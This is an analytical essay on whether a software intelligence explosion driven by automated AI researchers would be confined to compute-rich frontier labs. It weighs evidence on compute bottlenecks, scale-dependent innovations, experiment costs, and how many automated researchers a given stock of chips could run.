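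A year later both economists co-wrote, with others, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which says the shape of this production function isn't at all obvious. It depends on how much research benefits from extra intelligence and on how AI researchers differ from human ones, both of which the paper describes as poorly understood. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that running experiments is now the best way to improve the evidence.

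*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different kind of elasticity, 0.61, which describes how well one research task can replace another. The paper divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do while others still need people. Software progress explodes in 49% of its simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random, but compute in this model only runs automated researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute and warns that the model can't show when a shortage of it would prevent an explosion. An elasticity below 1 is also less of an obstacle in this model because AI can keep taking over tasks until people have almost none left, whereas better AI doesn't automatically remove the need for experiments.

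### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, researchers at Epoch AI had raised the bottleneck objection using a study of American manufacturing, which found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. They argued that if AI research is similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson converts each elasticity into a *max speed*, the pace research would reach with unlimited labour and today's chips, as a multiple of today's pace. With equal weights on labour and compute, the max speed is 2^(1/|ρ|). An elasticity of 0.7 gives a max speed of about 6. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to max speeds from 2 to 100.

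Davidson thinks most of these estimates are too low for AI research. Economists typically measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also mostly measured what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods the estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses reorganise around whatever is plentiful. A factory might take decades to do that, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking automated researchers could do it in days or weeks.

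He also gives an extreme example of how labour could in principle replace compute. A lab with enough automated researchers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But those researchers run on chips themselves, so this would use far more compute than running the experiment directly.

A stronger reply is that an explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster, while the economic estimates only describe what happens when an employer adds more of them. Whitfill and Wu's data have the same limitation, because their model treats all labour as alike. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that better researchers could raise the ceiling. If a better researcher gets 2.3 times as much from each hour of chip time, the effect is like multiplying K by 2.3.

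Davidson also finds the low max speeds hard to believe. He asked AI researchers what they would do with unlimited skilled labour, and their ideas included stopping unpromising tests early, running smaller ones, designing better ones and optimising every part of the software. On that basis, he considers a max speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These are informed guesses, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the max speed is low.

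A thought experiment challenges the sceptic's position. A hypothetical company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its employees think at a tenth of normal speed and are no better than the median engineer. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI does. If replacing those employees with today's staff speeds up research a great deal, it would be an odd coincidence for the gains to stop exactly there. The sceptic can answer that the present is a special point, because labs now pay very high prices for both chips and top researchers, which suggests that both are scarce. In the slow-thinking company, extra chips might sit idle because nobody had time to use them.

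### Counting near-frontier experiments

Software progress can reduce the compute that experiments need. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Software progress then multiplies experiments as well as researchers, so K in the production function becomes A·K. If both inputs grow in proportion to A, so does F, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β, whatever the elasticity.

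This works only if training and inference become more efficient at similar rates, because most experiments involve training while automated researchers run on inference. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per researcher, and σ is below 1, experiments will hold back the whole process.

A sceptic can also point out that if a lab uses every efficiency gain to train a more capable model, the near-frontier experiments that matter become more demanding just as fast, so the lab can run no more of them than before. For a time, the lab could instead use the gains to build models of the same ability that need less compute. It could then run more automated researchers and more tests of models at that level, but the researchers would not get smarter in the meantime.

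Davidson gives two answers of his own. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a lab's compute. Second, he says the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

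The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of near-frontier experiments that can be run worldwide can fall while the number each company can run stays the same. A company that devotes half its compute to experiments, each using 1% of its total, can run 50 of them whether its budget is $1 million or $100 million. If labs grew their experiment budgets along with their training runs, we can't learn from the last decade what happens when near-frontier experiments become scarce inside a lab.

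How many such tests a lab can run depends heavily on which estimate of its spending is right. Suppose a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of the compute of a year's final training runs. If OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024, it could have run 900 near-frontier experiments that year. If they used one third as much, the ratio Whitfill and Wu used, it could have run 33.

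Davidson's last reply is that AI research could take several routes, and an explosion needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments. The CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest link, but he thinks the strongest route may matter more. Chan and colleagues list similar ways around the bottleneck: better extrapolation from small tests, software that makes experiments more efficient, approaches that rely less on compute, and progress that needs no experiments. Both a lab and an outsider with the same models could use all of these, though the outsider would have more reason to.

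Davidson therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But his formula suggests it matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if ρ is 0.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says in the note that the estimate is rough, and he isn't sure that he disagrees with Epoch's researchers about the overall conclusion.

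### When the bottleneck favours the labs

If labour can't replace experiments, an outsider with few chips can't produce a software intelligence explosion, but a lab with a fixed stock of chips may not be able to either. If labour replaces experiments easily, the lab can produce one, and the outsider's shortage of chips matters much less.

Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, no value of the elasticity σ allows a lab to sustain an explosion but rules one out for an outsider with equally good AI, because none of the conditions contains K, the amount of compute. When σ is below 1, and assuming ideas don't get easier to find, neither can sustain an explosion. When σ is 1 or more, both face the same condition.

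The "only there" claim can still use a looser definition. Even with σ below 1, progress may speed up greatly before it reaches the ceiling, and Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. A large enough spurt would have most of the consequences that people worry about. The ceiling is also proportional to experiment compute, so an outsider with 1% of the lab's chips for experiments has a ceiling 1% as high:

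| Elasticity σ | Lab's max speed | Max speed with 1% of the lab's experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 0.87 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

(All speeds are multiples of the lab's pace today, with equal weights and unlimited labour.)

If an explosion means reaching at least ten times the lab's present pace, the lab needs σ above about 0.77 and the outsider needs σ above about 0.91. Between those values, scarce experiment compute would confine the explosion to the lab. This range narrows to 0.77 to 0.87 for a rival with a tenth of the lab's experiment compute, and to 0.77 to 0.81 for one with half, like DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

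The choice of ten is arbitrary, and a higher bar would move the range upwards. The answer also depends on whose starting pace is the baseline. An outsider with 1% of the lab's labour and 1% of its experiment compute starts at 1% of the lab's pace, and could speed up from there by the same factor as the lab. To the outsider this might well look like an explosion, though the lab would be far ahead.

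When σ is above the middle range, the outsider's problem becomes a shortage of researchers. At σ = 1, the lab would need 100 times its present labour to move ten times faster, while the outsider would need 10,000 times the lab's present labour to reach the same pace. There is no ceiling on the outsider's pace, but it may not have enough chips to run that many researchers.

*AI 2027* is hard to reconcile with the middle range of σ. The multipliers in its takeoff forecast reach 2,000. If extra labour alone produced that figure, with chips fixed and labour and compute weighted equally, σ would have to be at least 0.92, and an actor with 1% of the experiment compute could then reach 20 times today's pace. Much of the scenario's speed-up comes from better research taste instead, but any actor with the model would have that too.

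The estimates don't settle whether the true elasticity is in the middle range. Whitfill and Wu's two main results are 2.58, which is above it, and −0.10, which is below it. Their alternative figure of 0.89 falls inside, as does the lower half of the range Davidson prefers. If the elasticity were 0.7, the manufacturing figure, even a lab couldn't reach ten times its present pace.

In the near-frontier version, N depends on an actor's experiment compute relative to its training runs. Whitfill and Wu compared each company's experiment compute with its own training compute. By that measure, an outsider with 1% of a lab's compute for both experiments and training can run as many near-frontier experiments as the lab, but on much smaller models. The outsider is at a disadvantage only if useful tests have to be close in size to the largest training runs in the world. It could then run 9 tests a year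 if the lab can run 900, or one every three years if the lab can run 33 a year. The right measure depends on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux of the whole debate.

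## Whether cheap experiments can replace large ones

An actor with few chips can still run many experiments on small models. Whether these experiments help it keep up with a frontier lab depends on how well the results carry over to large models, and often they don't carry over. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

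Ideas like these waste an outsider's time, but the lab argument relies more on *scale-dependent innovations*, which are improvements whose benefit grows with training compute. Small tests understate that benefit. If most important improvements are scale-dependent, an outsider might reject them after a disappointing test, or adopt them and gain little.

### How much past progress depended on scale

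Ho and others estimated in 2024 that a developer in 2023 could match a language model result from 2012 with 1/22,000 of the training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that efficiency gain to particular changes.

They swapped a small transformer's modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts text. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the architecture that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to about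 76, roughly 290 times too small to explain the figure of 22,000.

They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations (FLOP), their figure for a notable 2023 model, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, cut it by another factor of 3.7.

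With the smaller changes included, their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of those doublings. An earlier version of the study, quoted in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, gave 91% at higher compute. For someone training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of research may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips.

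These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that the study extends their trend by five or more orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better than the study suggests, because researchers have put far less effort into tuning large ones. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, but this check assumes that the trends stay straight.

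If the reconstruction is right, an outsider gains less from the same ideas, but still quite a lot. The efficiency gain is 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at 10²² FLOP, so each hundredfold cut in compute between those points reduces the gain about fivefold on average. By this rough interpolation, an actor with 1% of the compute of the 2023 model would have become about 600 times more efficient over the period.

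### Why this lowers estimates of r

Scale dependence also affects estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word. Compared with LSTMs, these models seem to become about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The apparent gains over LSTMs come from making the models bigger, which makes better use of an old invention, and not from any new one.

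Estimates of r usually credit researchers with any software progress that came from scaling up existing ideas. Ho therefore describes scale dependence as a compute bottleneck: if much of past progress came from scaling up a few good ideas, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't expect the same progress from research alone.

The correction could be large. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found software progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Since r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, switching from the frontier figure to the small-scale one multiplies r by ln 1.5 / ln 2.5, or 0.44. This would reduce the highest central estimate of r that Chan and colleagues use from 1.9 to 0.84, below the explosive threshold.

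Ho also gives a reason to revise r upwards. Some existing estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, whereas his best guess is now a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. By the same formula, this would roughly double r. He isn't sure which correction is bigger. He now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, and puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

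He also doubts that scale dependence explains everything. Models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. If better data can keep improving models of a fixed size, the bottleneck is weaker than Gundlach's results suggest.

The lab can't scale up during a software intelligence explosion either, but it is already at a large scale. If its automated researchers discover something like the transformer, the lab gets the full benefit at once, while an outsider who makes the same discovery gets a fraction of it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula for AI capabilities C:

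C = min(A, T) · T

Here A is software quality and T is training compute. Better software raises C only until A reaches T, after which C stays at T². An outsider with 1% of the lab's training compute therefore has a ceiling 1/10,000 as high as the lab's. Because both have ceilings, neither can sustain an explosion on software alone in this model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to scale up and had little reason to look for anything else. If so, the historical record reflects what researchers were looking for, and we can't infer from it that good small-scale methods are rare. An outsider with a fixed budget would look for different methods.

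I find this only partly convincing. Academic groups have always had small budgets, so they have had a strong incentive to look for methods that work well on them. Ho asks why nobody has already found big improvements at fixed compute if they are easy to find. The obvious answer is that nobody has yet had a million automated researchers to look for them, but the usual argument is that the frontier labs will be the ones with those researchers.

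### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers can judge an idea by training models of several sizes and extending the trend, rather than relying on a single small test. This works because loss tends to follow a *scaling law*, in which each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of the loss by about the same proportion.

Suppose a team compares an old training method with a new one at three sizes. The numbers here are invented and show only the avoidable loss, so lower is better:

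| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The new method looks worse at the smallest size, but its avoidable loss falls by 25% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 20% for the old method. If both trends continue, the new method will have about 25% less avoidable loss than the old one at 10²⁴ FLOP. Together, the six small runs use about 1/4,500 as much compute as one run at that size.

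Chan and colleagues say that extrapolation from very small runs is already possible, citing two papers on scaling laws. The history of scaling laws also shows how extrapolation can fail. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others used them to work out how to divide a compute budget, and recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but increasingly different results at larger ones. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the test models and partly to details such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

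Gundlach estimates that by 2023 this mistake would have raised the training compute needed by a factor of 3.7. An outsider who made a similar mistake would waste nearly three quarters of its training compute but would still end up with a working model.

Gundlach's results themselves depend on extrapolation, which is a problem for the lab argument. The largest runs in the study used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about 17 minutes at full speed. We should put much trust in the 88% only if we can trust extrapolation from runs this small, and in that case a researcher with a single chip could have discovered that transformers would pull far ahead of LSTMs at scale.

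Someone who thinks the labs' compute gives them an advantage could reply that Gundlach's team already knew which two architectures to compare. Researchers looking for the next transformer have to test many candidates, most of them useless, and find good settings for each before its scaling trend is informative. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took years to work out how to scale transformers well. The whole search can therefore take a lot of compute even if each comparison takes little, although automated researchers might be good at this kind of tuning.

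Josephson thinks labs have the advantage here because they can run a "small" experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is little compared with a full training run but far more than independent researchers can use. He suspects that tests of this size can usually reveal a scale-dependent improvement without a full-sized test.

### What past innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind the main training runs of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

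The transformer, the most important scale-dependent innovation on Gundlach's list, did not take a large experiment to discover. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. All the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or some 11 hours on an H100 at full speed. The transformer's advantage was already visible at that scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues calculate from the original results in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that it needed at most a twentieth of the compute of the best earlier model to translate English into French equally well.

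Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a limit, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their chips for longer.

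Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment as much weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations need not provide half of the benefit. A quarter of the innovations used almost no computation because they only do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check that they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a training run across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Improvements of this kind also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

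Excluding innovations that used almost no computation, the computation used by the experiments in Barnett's list grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so the cost of a typical set of experiments nearly doubled annually. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 10 to 100 times less computation than the largest models took in 2025, but far beyond the reach of most university groups.

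Whether a software intelligence explosion would happen only inside frontier labs depends partly on whether experiments grow as fast as the largest training runs. Barnett's figures suggest that they grew more slowly. The training compute of notable models rose about fourfold a year, so the published experiments shrank by nearly 40% a year relative to those models. An actor with a constant budget would still fall behind, but more slowly than if experiments had to keep pace with the largest training runs.

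All of this concerns the compute that researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since they used more when they had more. But Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. He leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research the innovation built on, and most of the later tests that showed it still worked in larger models. He also can't include innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret, which may have required much bigger experiments.

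### Discovering, validating and using an idea

Sanderson, Josephson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimate that two compute-dependent innovations, the transformer and the mixture of experts, cut training compute by factors of 20 to 50 and 7 to 11 respectively. The compute-independent innovations saved much less. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which help a model keep track of word order, each cut training compute by a factor of about 1.7. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

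The team tested some of these changes on two small models. Each figure is the compute the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the compute needed with the change, so anything below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
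| FlashAttention (faster use of the chip's memory) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the last two rows as support for their distinction, since both changes did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. I think the table is weak evidence, because neither change ever became useful and the benefit of the three supposedly compute-independent changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The figures for sparse attention also conflict. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the team's definition should give a number above 1.

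Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". The transformer's history supports this better for validation than for development. Discovering an idea, validating it and using it at scale are separate steps that take very different amounts of compute.

An outsider can discover ideas that matter at the frontier. The inventors of the transformer worked at Google, but they used eight chips for their experiments, which many others could have afforded to run. An outsider would struggle most with ideas that make small models worse, because it might abandon them before reaching the size at which they start to help.

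Validating results at large scale is harder. An outsider can run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate, which should be enough to find many promising ideas and reject many bad ones. But it can't confirm that a trend continues at a size it lacks the compute to run. A frontier lab can test the same prediction at that size and learn from the result how far to trust its next one.

The outsider does worst at using a scale-dependent idea, because that takes compute for training. The outsider can train a better small model, but whoever trains the largest model benefits most. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the benefit as a multiplier that rises with total compute. It also warns that frontier companies may keep their own innovations secret, which would slow progress for everyone with smaller models.

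An outsider has to complete all three steps to have its own explosion, because its automated researchers improve only if it can turn their ideas into a better model. If it discovers a scale-dependent method and publishes it, that may mainly speed up the labs.

### Improvements after the main training run

The studies so far concern the main training run. Developers also improve models afterwards, by training them further on particular tasks (*post-training*) or by building software around them that lets them use tools, check their work and attempt a problem several times. These improvements may suit a small actor better.

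Estimates collected by Ho suggest that a single improvement of this kind is often equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute. For the first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, the gain on difficult science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about 10 times more training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

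The experiments should also need less compute. Barnett notes that post-training generally uses much less compute than the main training run, although this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A developer can test a new tool or a new way of organising an AI agent's work just by running an existing model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI researchers to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as getting better performance out of a finished model, and less with new architectures.

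However, these methods need a strong model to start with. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very important for models of GPT-4's size. So the value of post-training can also depend on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues say the same may be true of the software around AI agents. But an outsider may not have to pay for the large training run, because it can start from a strong model that someone else has published. It could then discover, validate and use an improvement on the same few chips.

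Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training of one model as a possible way to avoid waiting for new training runs, but say nobody knows its limits. Ho wonders whether better practice tasks for reinforcement learning could drive an explosion on their own. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, looks less promising because it does not by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. One early example did keep 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Reasoning takes more compute per answer, so an outsider that relied on it could run fewer automated researchers.

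### An experiment that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill have proposed measuring the value of experiment compute directly, by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much innovation each produces. Random assignment is important because the best researchers otherwise tend to work where there is more compute. They also propose more tests of how well methods developed on small models work on larger ones.

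*AI 2027* relies partly on a guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would keep 40% of their speed. The budget experiment would replace that guess with a measurement. If those researchers produced only a tenth as much, an outsider's prospects would be much worse than the forecast implies. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal doesn't measure the effect of a smaller budget, because they gave every researcher the same amount of chip time.

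A team with a small budget might find many improvements that help only small models, so someone would have to retest the best ideas in much larger runs. Ho and Whitfill accept that few organisations could afford to do this at the frontier. According to Ho, even Gundlach's study used small models because the team was short of compute.

The question was still open in September 2026. Chan and colleagues wrote that more data was needed to establish whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Cunningham and colleagues listed field experiments inside frontier labs among the work still to be done.

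## How many automated researchers a given amount of compute can run

Compute also limits how many AI systems can think up experiments. The second premise of the lab argument is that an explosion needs a very large number of automated researchers, and that only a frontier lab has enough chips to run them. It's unclear how many an explosion would need, but we can estimate how many a frontier lab could run, and how many an actor with a hundredth or a thousandth of its chips could.

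### From tokens to researchers

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which average about three quarters of a word. Each token takes computation, so a given stock of chips can produce only a limited number a day. Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers the chips can run by dividing this daily supply by the number of tokens that go into one researcher's day of work.

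They put OpenAI's supply at about 10¹³ tokens a day. They assume a day of work takes 5 × 10⁵ tokens, the average output of models in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the supply by this figure gives 20 million researchers. If a day of work takes ten times more or ten times fewer tokens, the answer is 2 million or 200 million. These figures count researchers by the work done, so one copy that does ten days' work in a day counts as ten researchers.

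The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), which estimates OpenAI's supply of tokens in two ways. The first is based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day from GPT-5. The second is based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for developers who use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. The paper's median estimate is 19 trillion tokens a day.

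Epoch also measured a day's work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million AI workers. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

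Chan and colleagues' range reflects only uncertainty about how many tokens a day of work takes. Their estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computation to run as today's models. If such a system needed a hundred times as much computation for a day's work, OpenAI could run 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million.

The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research, although the company needs much of it to serve customers. Epoch put inference at 44% of OpenAI's total compute. If automated researchers instead got 6% of the total, as they do at the end of Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, there would be about 2.7 million of them.

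### The same calculation for smaller actors

The workforce is proportional to the number of chips, so scaling it down is easy:

| Share of OpenAI's inference compute | H100 equivalents (2025) | Chan and colleagues' estimate (range) | Epoch's estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 480,000 | 20 million (2 million to 200 million) | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 1% | 4,800 | 200,000 (20,000 to 2 million) | 70,000 (4,000 to 3 million) |
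| 0.1% | 480 | 20,000 (2,000 to 200,000) | 7,000 (400 to 300,000) |

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, an actor with 1% of OpenAI's inference compute could run 20 times as many automated researchers as the labs have staff, and an actor with 0.1% could run 2 times as many. At the low end of their ranges, the actor with 0.1% could run only a few hundred or a few thousand, no more than a lab employs now.

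This counts against the claim that an explosion would happen only inside compute-rich frontier labs. A few thousand people at each lab have been enough to keep software improving quickly, though they also had a growing supply of chips and many ideas from outside. If an explosion requires more than 200,000 automated researchers, the reason would have to be something other than the amount of labour AI research has needed so far.

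The small actor needs some of its chips to test its researchers' ideas, but running the researchers themselves takes few chips. Chan and colleagues' central estimate implies about 40 researchers per H100, so an actor with 4,800 H100s could run about 20,000 researchers on a tenth of them. About five researchers would then have to share each of the remaining 4,320 chips for experiments. The actor would probably run short of experiment compute long before it ran short of researchers.

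### What fewer researchers do to speed

Because the feedback equation raises research labour to the power λ, an actor with the same software as a lab and 1% of its automated researchers is slower by a factor of 100^λ:

| λ | Slowdown with 1% of the lab's researchers | Slowdown with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 630-fold | 16,000-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 32-fold |

Chan and colleagues use an average λ of 1.4, while 0.5 is only an illustration of strongly diminishing returns. They assume that the lab's first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. An actor with 1% as many researchers would then need about 237 years for its own first doubling if λ is 1.4, and just under four years if λ is 0.5.

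But the 4.5 months is today's pace, which labs reached with human researchers. If a lab really replaced its staff with 20 million automated researchers, the equation would predict a sudden jump in speed before any feedback began. Suppose the lab has 2,000 human researchers now. Its workforce would grow 10,000-fold, and the time for each actor's first doubling would be:

| λ | Lab with 20 million researchers | Actor with 200,000 | Actor with 20,000 |
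|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30 seconds | 5 hours | 5 days |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 1.4 days | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

Nobody could train and test even a small model, learn from the result and improve the software within 30 seconds. The equation with λ at 1.4 must therefore be wrong over a jump this large, and something other than the number of researchers must set the pace. The small actors' figures are not credible forecasts either, because the equation leaves out experiments. Still, by this arithmetic, both would progress faster than a frontier lab does today. The 630-fold slowdown is relative to a fully automated lab running at a theoretical speed that no lab could reach.

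### Why λ is so uncertain

When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, software's growth rate is λ/β times that of research effort. Data from such a period can therefore be used to estimate the ratio, r, but not λ itself. For example, λ = 1.4 with β = 1.01 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.36 both give an r of about 1.39, so they fit the same steady history equally well. But they imply very different outcomes if the workforce suddenly becomes a hundred times larger or smaller.

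To tell them apart, researchers need to see how quickly progress responds to abrupt changes in research effort. AI's history is of little help. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software in each field, so they had to assume that the software improved steadily. They also point out that economists designed this kind of model for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, not for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years.

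Ho and Whitfill estimate that labs spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on people. If those shares reflect each input's contribution, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, then the rate of progress scales with the number of researchers to the power of only λ/3. At λ = 1, an actor with 1% of a lab's researchers and 1% of its experiment compute is still 100 times slower. That slowdown is the product of a factor of 4.6 from having fewer researchers and a factor of 22 from having less experiment compute.

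The same adjustment divides all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r by three, which puts them below 1. With those values, the lab would not have a software intelligence explosion either.

### How many researchers can usefully work at once

A value of λ that is correct for today's workforce might not hold for a much larger one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods by duplicating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

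Standard models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress to some extent, so that progress can go arbitrarily fast with enough of them. Trammell considers this implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double within ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

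He proposes that effective research effort depends on the scarcer of two things, the raw supply of researchers and what he calls *parallelization technology*, the tools for dividing and coordinating their work. In the simplest form,

effective research = min(R, P)

where R is the number of researchers and P is the number who can usefully work at once with today's tools. When R is above P, adding researchers achieves nothing until the tools improve.

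Trammell gives two reasons why P is finite in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. The second is that researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Automated researchers may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He therefore expects a large one-time jump in P when they take over the research. But copies of one model share its biases, and Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

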